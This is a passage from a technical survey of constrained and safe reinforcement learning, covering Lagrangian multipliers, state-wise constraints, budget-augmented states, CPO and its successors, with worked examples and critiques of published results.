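*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) applies the same method to language models. It trains a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm, then fine-tunes the language model with PPO and adjusts λ by dual ascent. The constraint limits the average cost over prompts and responses. Suppose harmful responses have positive costs and the limit is zero. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4 and the model meets the constraint, although a tenth of its responses are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng et al., 2024) addresses this problem by penalising the excess cost on each prompt, so that very safe answers to some prompts cannot offset harmful answers to others. This is still a training objective and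 does not guarantee that any single response is safe.

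## Why zero-violation limits are hard for multipliers, and multipliers that vary by state

Dual ascent works because λ can fall again once the policy spends less than its budget. With a hard state constraint the budget is zero, so this can never happen. The update becomes

λ ← λ + η J_c(π),

so λ rises after every violation and never comes down. (In practice it can fall, but only by mistake, when a neural network predicts a negative cost.) No policy is strictly feasible, so the zero-duality-gap theorem no longer applies. Even where the gap is still zero, there may be no finite λ at which d(λ) equals the best permitted reward.

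### A problem no finite multiplier can solve

Suppose a robot can cross a line by a distance a between 0 and 1. It earns a reward of a and incurs a cost of a², and the budget is zero. The only acceptable choice is a = 0, with a reward of 0. The Lagrangian is a − λa², and for any λ of at least 1/2 its maximum is at

a = 1/(2λ).

The robot therefore crosses the line for every finite multiplier λ. Raising λ from 5 to 50 shortens the crossing from 0.1 to 0.01 but doesn't prevent it. The maximum value is d(λ) = 1/(4λ), which tends to 0 as λ grows. This limit equals the best permitted reward, so the duality gap is zero, but no finite λ attains the limit.

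Crossing the line by a small amount a gives a reward of a and a cost of a², so the reward per unit of cost is 1/a, which grows without limit as a shrinks. If the cost were a instead, any λ above 1 would keep the robot behind the line. The same difficulty arises when the cost is not graded, because a² could be the probability of a collision with a cost of 1.

Dual ascent is slow here. Each update adds η/(4λ²), so after t updates λ is roughly the cube root of 3ηt/4. With η = 1, λ is about 9 after a thousand updates and 91 after a million, and the crossing shrinks from 0.055 to 0.0055. Reducing the crossing tenfold therefore takes a thousand times as many updates. The total cost during training also keeps growing with λ, because it equals λ/η.

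Allowing a small violation makes the optimal multiplier finite. For a budget b above zero, the best choice is a = √b and the optimal multiplier is 1/(2√b), which is 5 for b = 0.01 and 50 for b = 0.0001.

### Finite problems have a finite price

In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, a finite optimal multiplier exists if any policy satisfies the constraint, even with a budget of zero. Reward and cost are both linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so the problem is a linear programme. A linear programme with an optimal solution always has optimal multipliers, even when no policy is strictly feasible. The best reward, plotted against the budget, consists of a finite number of straight pieces, so it cannot have infinite slope at zero as √b does.

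When the budget is zero, any λ above the optimal multiplier λ* rules out violations. At λ*, no policy scores higher than the best violation-free reward, and raising λ further lowers the score of every policy with a positive cost. In the earlier example with two routes, λ* is still 6 with a zero budget. If dual ascent starts from λ = 0 with η = 0.4, the robot takes the fast route at most 16 times and then always takes the slow one. The endless cycle disappears because λ never decreases.

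The finite multiplier may still be very large. If the robot at the line can choose only multiples of ε, then λ* is 1/ε, or 10,000 for steps of 0.0001. As the steps shrink towards a continuous action, λ* grows without bound. If an action earns one extra unit of reward and causes a violation once in 10,000 attempts, λ must exceed 10,000 to deter it. With λ at 10,000, an error of 0.001 in the estimated cost changes an action's score by 10.

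### Why each state needs its own price

With a budget of exactly zero, a single limit on average cost is equivalent to a separate limit for each starting state. This equivalence fails if some starting states are infeasible. No policy can then bring the average to zero, so a single multiplier λ keeps rising, and the penalty grows even in states where the policy is already safe.

It also fails once the designer allows a small positive budget, since a policy can then exceed the budget from one state and offset this by staying under it from another. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed this in a double-pendulum task, where algorithms with an average limit learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others.

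A single multiplier also fits states badly when the reward for violating the constraint differs between them. Suppose a shortcut causes one violation wherever the robot takes it, but earns 2 units of reward from state A and 50 from state B. A single multiplier λ must exceed 50 to deter the shortcut in both states, although a little over 2 would be enough at A. If the critic overestimates the violations from a harmless action at A by 0.1, λ deducts more than 5 units from that action's score, whereas a multiplier suited to A would deduct about 0.2. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a uniform penalty leaves policies too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

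The remedy is a multiplier λ(x) for each state:

L(π, λ) = E[V^π(x) − λ(x)(F^π(x) − b)],

where the average is over starting states and F^π is the cost value function. A continuous state space needs infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network has to approximate them.

### Feasible Actor-Critic

Ma and colleagues added such a network to soft actor-critic. Their algorithm, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), gathers experience and trains its critics Q_r and Q_c as SAC-Lagrangian does. It then updates two other networks.

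1. The actor reduces the average of −Q_r(x, u) + λ(x)(Q_c(x, u) − b), together with a term that encourages varied actions.
2. The multiplier network changes its parameters ξ by β(Q_c(x, u) − b)∇λ(x), where β is the step size and ∇λ(x) measures how λ(x) responds to each parameter. This raises λ(x) where the predicted cost exceeds the limit and lowers it where there is slack.

In the navigation experiments, the actor was updated every four gradient steps and the multiplier network every twelve, which gave the policy time to adjust to each change in the multipliers.

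Ma and colleagues also use the multipliers to identify infeasible states. At the optimum, λ(x) is zero where the cost is below the limit and can be positive where the cost equals the limit. At an infeasible state, the cost exceeds the limit under every policy, so each update increases λ(x). Ma and colleagues treat any value above 2 as a sign of infeasibility, a threshold based on the relative size of the reward and cost gradients. In one episode they selected, the multiplier exceeded 2 near a moving block. The robot turned round and waited, and the multiplier fell once the block moved away.

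But a large multiplier does not prove that a state is infeasible. In the a² problem, λ grows without bound even though a safe choice is always available. With a zero limit, exact updates could never lower the multiplier of any state. FAC avoids this by using a positive limit. Its Safety Gym tests allowed a discounted cost of up to 10, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to unsafe actions in 10% of steps. A state that counts as "feasible" in these tests may therefore lead to many violations.

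The table compares FAC with two algorithms that use a single multiplier. TRPO-Lagrangian builds on trust region policy optimisation, the forerunner of PPO. An episode is dangerous if more than 10% of its steps have unsafe actions.

| Task and measure | FAC | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Button: return | 17.1 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Point Button: unsafe steps | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
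| Point Button: dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 52 | 66 |
| Car Goal: return | 7.5 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Car Goal: unsafe steps | 6.1% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Car Goal: dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 69 | 47 |

FAC had far fewer dangerous episodes, but part of the difference comes from its lower average. A policy that averages close to 10% will exceed 10% in many episodes even if it treats all states alike. Training the other algorithms to average 6% would separate the effect of state-dependent multipliers from the effect of a lower average.

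FAC also earned less reward on both navigation tasks, about a third less than PPO-Lagrangian on Car Goal. On simpler tasks with a speed limit of 1.5, it did better on both reward and staying within the limit. On the two-legged Walker2d robot, FAC earned a reward of 1651 at a speed of 1.30, compared with 1483 at 1.67 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

The loss of reward in navigation is expected, because the state-by-state limit is stricter. Ma and colleagues prove that when every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets the limit from each state also meets it on average. They also claim that the best reward under the state-by-state limit is at least as high as under the average limit. But the first result means that the state-by-state limit allows no policy that the average limit rules out, so its best reward cannot be higher. Both statements can therefore hold only if the two best rewards are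 equal. The proof of the second claim relies on a lemma that minimising a convex function of two variables over one of them gives a concave function of the other. The lemma is false, because minimising x² + y² over y gives x², which is convex.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FAC still oscillates during training and is sensitive to how the multiplier network learns.

### Fitting the multiplier by regression

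*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* attributes much of this oscillation to the network itself. Suppose one parameter w determines two multipliers, λ(A) = w and λ(B) = 3w. An excess cost of 1 at A raises w by β, so λ(A) rises by β and λ(B) by 3β, even though B had no excess cost. An excess of 1 at B raises λ(B) by 9β. True dual ascent would raise only the multiplier of the state with the excess, and by the same amount in each case. Larger networks can adjust multipliers more independently, but states still share parameters. Later training on other states can also lower a multiplier that a hazardous state still needs to be high.

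The method that the paper proposed in May 2026, ALaM, makes two changes. It first applies the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty to each state separately, so the policy maximises

J_r(π) − E[([max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))]² − λ(x)²)/(2ρ)],

where the penalty factor ρ is positive. The effective price at x is max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)). With λ(x) = 1, ρ = 5 and F(x) = 0.4, the policy faces a price of 3 immediately, before the multiplier network has learned anything.

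ALaM then trains the network by regression towards the target

max(λ(x) + ρF(x), 0),

by reducing the squared difference between the network's output and this value. In the two-state example with ρ = 1 and an excess of 1 at A only, a complete fit raises λ(A) by 0.1 and λ(B) by 0.3. A gradient-ascent step with β = 1 would raise them by 1 and 3. Regression limits the spillover, but at the price of a much smaller rise at A. A network that could adjust the two states separately would meet both targets exactly.

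The practical algorithm takes five small regression steps after every 200 policy updates. Where the target is positive, the first step points in the same direction as gradient ascent. The method differs from gradient ascent only if the target stays fixed for the remaining steps, because those steps can then correct multipliers that moved too far. In a direct comparison, replacing regression with gradient ascent produced larger oscillations and worse final policies.

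The penalty factor ρ also changes during training. After each multiplier update, the algorithm computes the root mean square of max(F(x), −λ(x)/ρ), which measures how far the constraints are from being satisfied. If the result exceeds 1/ρ, the algorithm raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5. Doubling ρ therefore takes 70 increases. Where a constraint is active, the remaining violation equals the latest change in λ(x) divided by ρ, so a larger ρ leaves a smaller violation for the same change.

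The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of each and 4 million steps per run. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among the algorithms compared, and it fluctuated less than FAC. Its multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, they rose around obstacles, because a faster robot takes longer to brake, and fell inside them, because it leaves sooner. FAC's multipliers became almost uniformly high at large speeds.

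The paper presents these results as curves and as an average across tasks, with each result scaled relative to the worst and best results on that task. On that scale, a gap of one violation per episode can look the same as a gap of a hundred, so the average does not measure how much safer ALaM is.

### What the convergence proof requires

ALaM comes with a proof that its multipliers converge to an optimal multiplier and that any limit of its policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly, that each policy update finds the true optimum, and that the return is concave in the policy and the feasibility function is convex in the policy.

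Convexity in the policy is a strong requirement. Suppose one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right. Both are safe, so F is zero for each. A policy that averages their steering angles drives straight into the obstacle, so its F is positive, whereas a convex F would be zero. The duality theorem for the CMDP avoids this problem by averaging how often policies take each action instead of the actions themselves. The paper states that this approach is difficult to extend to infinitely many state constraints, so it assumes convexity directly.

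The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. The a² problem has none, even though its return is concave, its cost is convex, and both are bounded and continuous. Adding the quadratic penalty does not create one. The robot then maximises a − λa² − ρa⁴/2, whose slope at a = 0 is still 1, so the robot crosses the line for every finite λ and ρ. With ρ = 5, λ reaches about 15 after a thousand updates and keeps growing. The distance the robot crosses by shrinks towards zero, but λ does not converge here as the theorem claims.

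The ALaM experiments relaxed the limit from F(x) ≤ 0 to F(x) ≤ 0.1, which makes strict feasibility possible. If the limit were enforced only at starting states, with γ = 0.99, a policy that was certain to violate the constraint at step 230 or later could still satisfy it. Training draws states from the whole record, which is stricter, but a state with a 10% chance of a violation at the next step would still pass.

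### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla and colleagues avoid multipliers altogether. Their method, Sauté RL, gives the policy an additional input z, the unspent budget, which starts at b and changes by

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(x_t))/γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs. In the experiments γ was 1, so z was the budget minus the cost so far. When z falls below zero, the environment replaces the reward with −n, where n is large. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy, because only the environment has changed.

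The extra input solves the earlier toy problem, in which no fixed penalty could make the agent stop after five units of damage. If z starts at 5, the agent earns 1 for going left a sixth time, but z falls to −1, so its reward on the next step is −n. Without discounting, the best policy for any n above 1 is to go left exactly five times and then end the episode.

The claim that the method is safe "almost surely" depends on an infinite n, which makes the expected penalty infinite if there is any chance of overspending. An optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must therefore stay within budget with probability 1. The finite penalty is a substantial assumption, because it requires some policy that never overspends. If no such policy exists from a given starting state, every policy has an infinite expected penalty and the theorem does not apply.

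A computer must use a finite n, which brings back the difficulty with finite multipliers. If a² is the probability of overspending, the robot maximises a − na² and chooses a = 1/(2n), so some risk always remains. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but concede that the policies may not always do so. In training on the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased that number again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

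Sootla and colleagues tested five trained policies for 100 episodes each on a task that required swinging up a single pendulum, and every episode stayed within the budget of 30. Even if all 500 episodes were independent, seeing no failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%. In Safety Gym, a few episodes exceeded the budget of 20.

The additional input improves performance in some tasks. Without it, the policy for the double pendulum left part of its budget unused and performed worse. The input also lets an engineer change the budget after training. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 had fewer violations at budgets of 40 and 80 than policies trained only at 60.

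Sauté RL is less suited to a hard state constraint. Its code divides each cost by the budget b to keep the numbers small, so b cannot be zero. With a positive budget, the guarantee limits the total cost, so the policy may still use the whole budget in every episode. Sootla and colleagues also state that the method does not prevent violations during training.

### The same idea for language models

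*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a language model without retraining it. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and z is the remaining safety budget. The system, InferenceGuard, repeatedly samples several short continuations and keeps the best. A small critic uses the model's internal activations and z to predict whether the finished response will stay within budget and how useful it will be. Continuations predicted to exceed the budget receive the penalty n.

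Ji and colleagues extend the almost-sure theorem to this setting, but the theorem still describes an optimal policy with an infinite penalty. InferenceGuard uses a finite search that can choose only among the continuations the model produces, and its critic learns from the original model's responses. With a budget of 10, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, stayed within the limit. For Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, the figure was 100%. Competing search methods that used a multiplier all produced some responses that exceeded the budget.

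Ji and colleagues use the same learned cost model to guide the search and to score the results for safety. The 100% figure therefore means that no test response scored above 10 on that model's scale, and a harmful response wrongly scored at 10 or below would count as safe. They leave jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) to future work.

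## Constrained policy optimisation: limiting each policy update

Dual ascent raises λ only after a policy has exceeded its cost limit. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues proposed predicting a new policy's cost before adopting it, and allowing only updates predicted to stay within the limit. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), solves for λ afresh at every update, so λ does not lag behind the policy. They presented CPO as the first policy search algorithm for CMDPs to guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout training for any class of policy, including neural networks. However, the guarantee is far weaker than this suggests at the settings they used.

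### Predicting the cost of a new policy

CPO makes its prediction from data that the current policy π has already collected. For a candidate policy π′, the predicted cost is

J_c(π′) ≈ J_c(π) + E[A_c(x, u)]/(1 − γ),

where the actions u come from π′ but the states x come from π. The formula would be exact if the states also came from π′. But the candidate has not run yet, so nobody knows which states it will visit. If it turns left where π went straight, it may reach places that do not appear in the data at all.

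CPO therefore considers only candidates that act much like π. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average divergence over the states that π visits must be at most δ. The policies within this limit form the trust region, an idea taken from TRPO. For a policy that draws steering angles from a bell curve of fixed width, δ = 0.01 lets the centre of the curve move by about 0.14 standard deviations. CPO searches the trust region for the candidate with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most b.

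### Solving for the step

Searching through neural networks directly is impractical, so CPO simplifies the problem again. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, g_r and g_c the gradients of predicted reward and cost, and e = J_c(π) − b the current excess over budget. For a small Δ, reward and cost are nearly linear. The KL divergence is zero at Δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is also zero and its leading term is quadratic. With H as its matrix of second derivatives, the problem becomes:

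maximise g_rᵀΔ subject to e + g_cᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

When both limits bind, the solution is

Δ = H⁻¹(g_r − λg_c)/κ,

where κ is the multiplier of the trust region. The Lagrangian method uses the same weighted difference of reward and cost, but here λ comes from solving the small problem, and with a single constraint there is a formula for it. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so CPO approximates the products H⁻¹g_r and H⁻¹g_c with an iterative method (conjugate gradients) instead of inverting the matrix.

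The smallest step that brings the linearised cost exactly to the budget has a quadratic size of e²/(2s), where s = g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c. Comparing this with δ gives three cases:

- If the policy is under budget and e²/(2s) exceeds δ, no step in the trust region can reach the limit. CPO ignores the constraint and takes an ordinary TRPO step.
- If e²/(2s) is at most δ, CPO solves the problem with both limits.
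- If the policy is over budget and e²/(2s) exceeds δ, no step in the trust region is enough. CPO then takes a recovery step, Δ = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹g_c, which lowers the cost as far as the trust region permits and ignores the reward.

A line search then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates of cost and KL divergence meet their limits. It uses the old data, so it can correct errors from the linear and quadratic approximations but not errors from a change in the states the robot visits.

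In the earlier two-route problem, a policy that takes the fast route with probability p has an expected return of 4 + 6p and an expected cost of p, and the cost budget is 0.25. Starting from p = 0.1 with δ = 0.01, CPO moves p to 0.142, 0.192, 0.248 and then 0.25, where it stays. The multiplier is 0 for the first three updates and 6 for the fourth. CPO thus settles on the mixture that dual ascent kept cycling around. Starting from p = 0.5, it takes three recovery steps, to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and reaches the budget on the fourth update. Its cost predictions are exact here because the robot makes only one decision.

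Yang, Zheng and colleagues consider recovery a serious weakness early in training. An untrained policy may need many updates before it can meet the limit, and until then CPO only reduces cost and learns nothing about the task.

### What the bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues limit the excess cost by limiting how much the visited states can change. Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. Let D be the total difference between the old and new distributions of visited states, adding up the absolute differences in probability. The error in the predicted cost is then at most Dε/(1 − γ). They prove that, within the trust region, D is at most √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ), which gives

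J_c(π′) ≤ b + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε passes about 0.07. To reach that threshold, the new policy only has to cause one additional unsafe step in every 14 visits to a single state near an obstacle. The trust region limits the average change across states, whereas ε depends on the worst state, even if π rarely visits it.

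The published experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the permitted excess about 5,600ε. The largest possible cost at this γ is 200, so the bound becomes uninformative once ε reaches about 0.036.

D can never exceed 2, because the absolute differences between two probability distributions sum to at most 2. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the trust region only limits D to 14, so using 2 instead reduces the permitted excess from 1,400ε to 200ε. This smaller figure holds for any new policy whose predicted cost is within budget, however far it is from the old one. At this γ, the trust region therefore adds nothing to the guarantee unless δ is below about 0.0002.

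The bound also assumes that CPO solves the original problem exactly with perfect estimates. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three further sources of error: the finite sample of experience, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inverse of H.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep the true cost within budget and never lower the reward. It adds a safety margin proportional to the square root of the KL divergence to the predicted cost. They rejected it because the steps would be too small. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and five units of unused budget, a step that leaves the predicted cost unchanged could have a KL divergence of at most 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than 0.01.

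In practice, CPO compensates for approximation errors by overstating the cost. A second network predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within a set number of steps (5 or 20 in the experiments), and CPO adds this probability to the cost of each step. In tests, this almost completely made up for the errors, although it does not come with a proof.

### Projection and first-order updates

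Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) needs no separate recovery rule. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update into two steps. The algorithm first takes a TRPO step that ignores cost. If the resulting policy is predicted to exceed the budget, the algorithm then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearised limit. Such a policy exists whenever the cost gradient is not zero.

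From p = 0.5 in the two-route problem, PCPO first raises p to 0.57 and then projects it to 0.25. The projection can leave the trust region, where the linear estimate of cost is less reliable. PCPO's published bound is therefore the same as CPO's when the current policy is within budget, but adds e²/(2s) to δ when the policy is over budget. In this example δ grows from 0.01 to 0.135, which makes the permitted excess 3.7 times as large.

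Across four simulated tasks, the paper reports 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. At equal reward, it reports 66 times fewer violations than CPO on one task and 15 times fewer on another. But all algorithms in these tests used δ = 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than the value in CPO's own experiments. This makes CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter, while δ does not limit PCPO's projection. In the two-route problem, CPO would need about 37 updates instead of four to return from p = 0.5, and PCPO would still need one. The choice of δ may therefore account for part of PCPO's advantage. Zhang and colleagues observe that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO.

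Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring distance to find the nearest policy. When they measured distance between the network's parameters, the policy satisfied the constraints better, but the reward tended to fluctuate. When they used KL divergence between the policies, the reward improved more steadily.

Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids H altogether. It first solves the trust-region problem as if the policy could assign any probability to each action. The solution is

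π*(u|x) ∝ π(u|x) exp((A_r(x, u) − λA_c(x, u))/κ).

For an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5, with κ = 1, the exponential is 4.5 at λ = 1 and 0.37 at λ = 6, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. FOCOPS then trains the neural network to match π*. It uses ordinary gradients and leaves out sampled states where the policy has already changed too much.

CPO's bound applies to π* if the current policy is within budget, but not to the network that imitates π*. Calculating the exact multipliers takes too much computation for large problems, so in practice FOCOPS fixes κ and adjusts λ by dual ascent. This makes it simpler than CPO but reintroduces a stored multiplier that can lag behind the policy.

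*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) introduced CUP, another first-order method that also improves the reward and then projects. According to Yang, Zheng and colleagues, CUP extends the formula for predicting reward and cost and does not need a convex approximation of the problem.

### Switching, barriers and penalties

Other methods replace the constrained step with a simpler rule. CRPO lowers the cost when the policy is over budget and raises the reward otherwise. It needs no multiplier and can start from an unsafe policy. In the two-route problem, though, p repeatedly rises above 0.25 and falls back, so the last iterate may be slightly over budget. Taking smaller steps reduces the size of these oscillations.

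Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward, so that it maximises

J_r(π) + m log(b − J_c(π)), with m > 0.

The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. For the two routes with m = 0.05, the maximum is at p = 0.242, where the reward is 5.45 instead of the optimal 5.5. A smaller m brings the solution's cost closer to the budget but makes the barrier steeper. The logarithm is undefined at or above the budget, so IPO has to start from a policy whose cost is below it. No such policy exists when the budget is zero, so the barrier cannot express a hard state constraint.

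P3O, a penalised version of PPO, subtracts w max(0, J_c(π) − b) from the objective. Unlike an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, this term is zero whenever the policy is within budget. In the two-route problem, p = 0.25 is the only maximum if w is above 6, so the policy can settle there, but if w is below 6, the best policy always takes the fast route. The designer therefore still has to choose a weight above the optimal multiplier without knowing what that multiplier is. In the earlier problem where a robot crosses a line by a distance a at a cost of a², no finite w prevents the crossing.

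### SGPC and the per-state limit

SGPC takes a different approach and adds a corrective term to Lagrangian algorithms that reuse stored experience. It works with SAC-Lagrangian and with TD3-Lagrangian, whose policy is deterministic. At each stored state, it makes small random changes to the actor's proposed action and asks the cost critic to score the results. With 16 or 64 candidates, including the unchanged action, it chooses the smallest value of

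0.1‖Δu‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(x, u + Δu) − b),

where ‖Δu‖₁ is the total size of the change. Training then pulls the actor towards the chosen action. The weight on this pull can rise but never fall, so if the actor becomes unsafe again, the pull returns at its previous strength. The robot always carries out the actor's own action, so SGPC does not filter out unsafe actions during training.

*SGPC* proves that the extra term leaves the optimal solution unchanged if the CMDP's optimal policy needs no correction. This condition fails in the two-route problem if the slow route is among the candidates and differs from the fast one by one unit of action. The fast route has a cost of 1, which is 0.75 above the limit. Switching to the slow route adds 0.1 to the score for the change in action and removes 0.75 for the excess cost. The optimal policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, so it needs correction.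 SGPC therefore applies the budget to individual actions, not only to their average, and may leave part of the budget unused.

### CPO against Lagrangian methods

In the original tests of CPO, Achiam and colleagues compared it with dual ascent on five simulated tasks, using the same trust-region steps for both. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while dual ascent often overshot or overcorrected. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with dual ascent stayed near its limit until it learned to run, around update 350, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. On all but one task, these comparisons used the overstated cost rather than the true number of unsafe steps.

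Later work did not support that ranking. Belouadah and colleagues cite Ray and colleagues' 2019 Safety Gym experiments as evidence that simpler first-order methods can match or beat trust-region methods such as CPO.

A recent comparison in *SGPC* used OmniSafe's implementations of CPO, CUP and SAC-Lagrangian. The researchers trained five policies for each algorithm on each task and tested each policy for 100 episodes. The table gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets, for a cost budget of 25.

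| Task | CPO | CUP | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 2369 (35.2) | 2164 (51.5) | 1331 (22.1) | 2886 (7.0) |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1802 (30.4) | 1727 (17.8) | 3322 (195.3) | 2658 (0.0) |
| Hopper velocity | 1105 (61.1) | 1386 (10.9) | 932 (17.1) | 1121 (4.0) |
| Walker2d velocity | 1520 (44.9) | 2136 (119.4) | 921 (27.1) | 2831 (1.5) |
| Humanoid velocity | 5393 (1.7) | 3966 (13.8) | 5974 (0.5) | 6006 (0.0) |
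| Point Goal | 7.1 (19.4) | 9.9 (18.5) | 20.6 (21.3) | 25.6 (12.6) |
| Car Goal | 12.1 (29.6) | 17.2 (11.9) | 34.8 (25.9) | 31.8 (13.0) |
| Point Button | 12.0 (31.1) | 6.9 (24.4) | 32.6 (26.9) | 29.4 (14.4) |

CPO's average cost exceeded the budget on six of the eight tasks, SAC-Lagrangian's on four and CUP's on two. SAC with SGPC stayed within budget on all eight. Some episodes were much worse than average. CPO's cost on Car Goal had a mean of 29.6 and a standard deviation of 108.5. Since costs cannot be negative, at least one test episode must have had more than 400 unsafe steps.

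The comparison does not show that Lagrangian multipliers handle constraints better than CPO's updates. Training lasted only 1 million steps on the first four tasks and 3 million on the rest, and CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when it ended. SAC reuses its experience, which is a large advantage when data are limited. A fair test of the constraint methods would pair each with the same underlying algorithm and train until the results stopped changing.

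The evidence for SGPC is stronger, because removing its extra term leaves an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm. On Walker2d, removing the term lowered SAC's reward from 2831 to 917 and raised its cost from 1.5 to 26.4. But the benefit varies. On Point Goal with a tighter budget of 5, TD3-Lagrangian earned 22.7 at a cost of 4.1, while the SGPC version earned 22.1 at a cost of 3.0. On Hopper, SAC's average cost was 4.0 with 16 candidate actions, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. This erratic variation suggests that five training runs are too few to measure the cost precisely.

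### Limiting the worst cost in an episode

CPO and most of its successors limit total cost, so they can trade one severe violation for many safe steps. State-wise constrained policy optimisation (SCPO), proposed in 2023, limits the expected worst cost in an episode instead. A maximum is not a sum, but tracking the highest cost so far turns it into one. Let M_t be the largest cost up to step t, starting from zero. At each step the algorithm charges only the increase:

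charge at step t = max(0, c(x_t) − M_{t−1}).

If four successive costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the maximum so far, M, rises by 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4. These increases are the charges, and they add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the episode. The next charge depends on M, so M has to become part of the state, just as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state. The charges must also be undiscounted, or they would not add up to the maximum. A CPO-style update can then limit their expected total.

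When the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, an episode's worst cost is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Its expectation is therefore the probability of a violation, which the designer can limit directly. The drawback is that only the robot's first unsafe step adds a penalty, because M is already 1 if the robot then stays in the hazard. Each episode also contains at most one penalty, so the cost critic has little to learn from when violations are rare.

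A policy can meet a limit on the expected maximum cost and still have bad episodes if the cost is graded, just as it can with a limit on the average total. For example, if the maximum cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 1 in the tenth, the mean is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.2. Absolute state-wise constrained policy optimisation (ASCPO), from 2024, replaces the limit on the expectation with a bound intended to hold with high probability.

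Cantelli's inequality shows how such a bound can work. A quantity with mean m and standard deviation σ reaches m + kσ or more with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). In the example, σ is 0.3, so with k = 3, m + kσ is 1.0 and the probability is at most 10%, which is exactly the share of bad episodes. This policy would therefore exceed a limit of 0.2 on m + kσ. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is named after the inequality and keeps CPO's cost predictions and trust region.

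Very small failure probabilities are much harder to guarantee this way. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires a k of about 100, so even a small error in the estimate of σ has a large effect. If violations are so rare that a batch of 1,000 episodes contains none, the estimated mean and standard deviation are both zero, and the policy appears to satisfy any limit.

Like a limit on average cost, a limit on the worst cost does not separate avoidable violations from unavoidable ones.

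## Feasibility functions: learning which states can be kept safe

To distinguish avoidable violations from unavoidable ones, an algorithm must identify which states are feasible. Checking feasibility directly would require testing whether h(x) ≤ 0 at infinitely many future steps. For a given policy π, a feasibility function F^π replaces these tests with one number per state.

Yang and colleagues (2023) set four conditions for such a function. To calculate the function, they use an operator R^π, which takes any guess F and returns an improved guess by looking one step ahead.

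1. Zero level set: F^π(x) ≤ 0 exactly on the feasible region of π.
2. Recursion: applying R^π to F^π leaves it unchanged.
3. Monotonicity: raising a guess anywhere never lowers the result of R^π.
4. Contraction: each application of R^π shrinks the largest difference between two guesses by at least the factor γ.

Because the update is a contraction, only one function satisfies the recursion, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, a hundred updates reduce the error to less than 0.003% of its initial size. Feasible policy iteration later uses monotonicity to guarantee that the feasible region never shrinks.

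Replacing π's action in R^π with the best available action at each step gives F*, which is zero or less on the maximum feasible region and positive everywhere else.

### Feasible states and feasible policies

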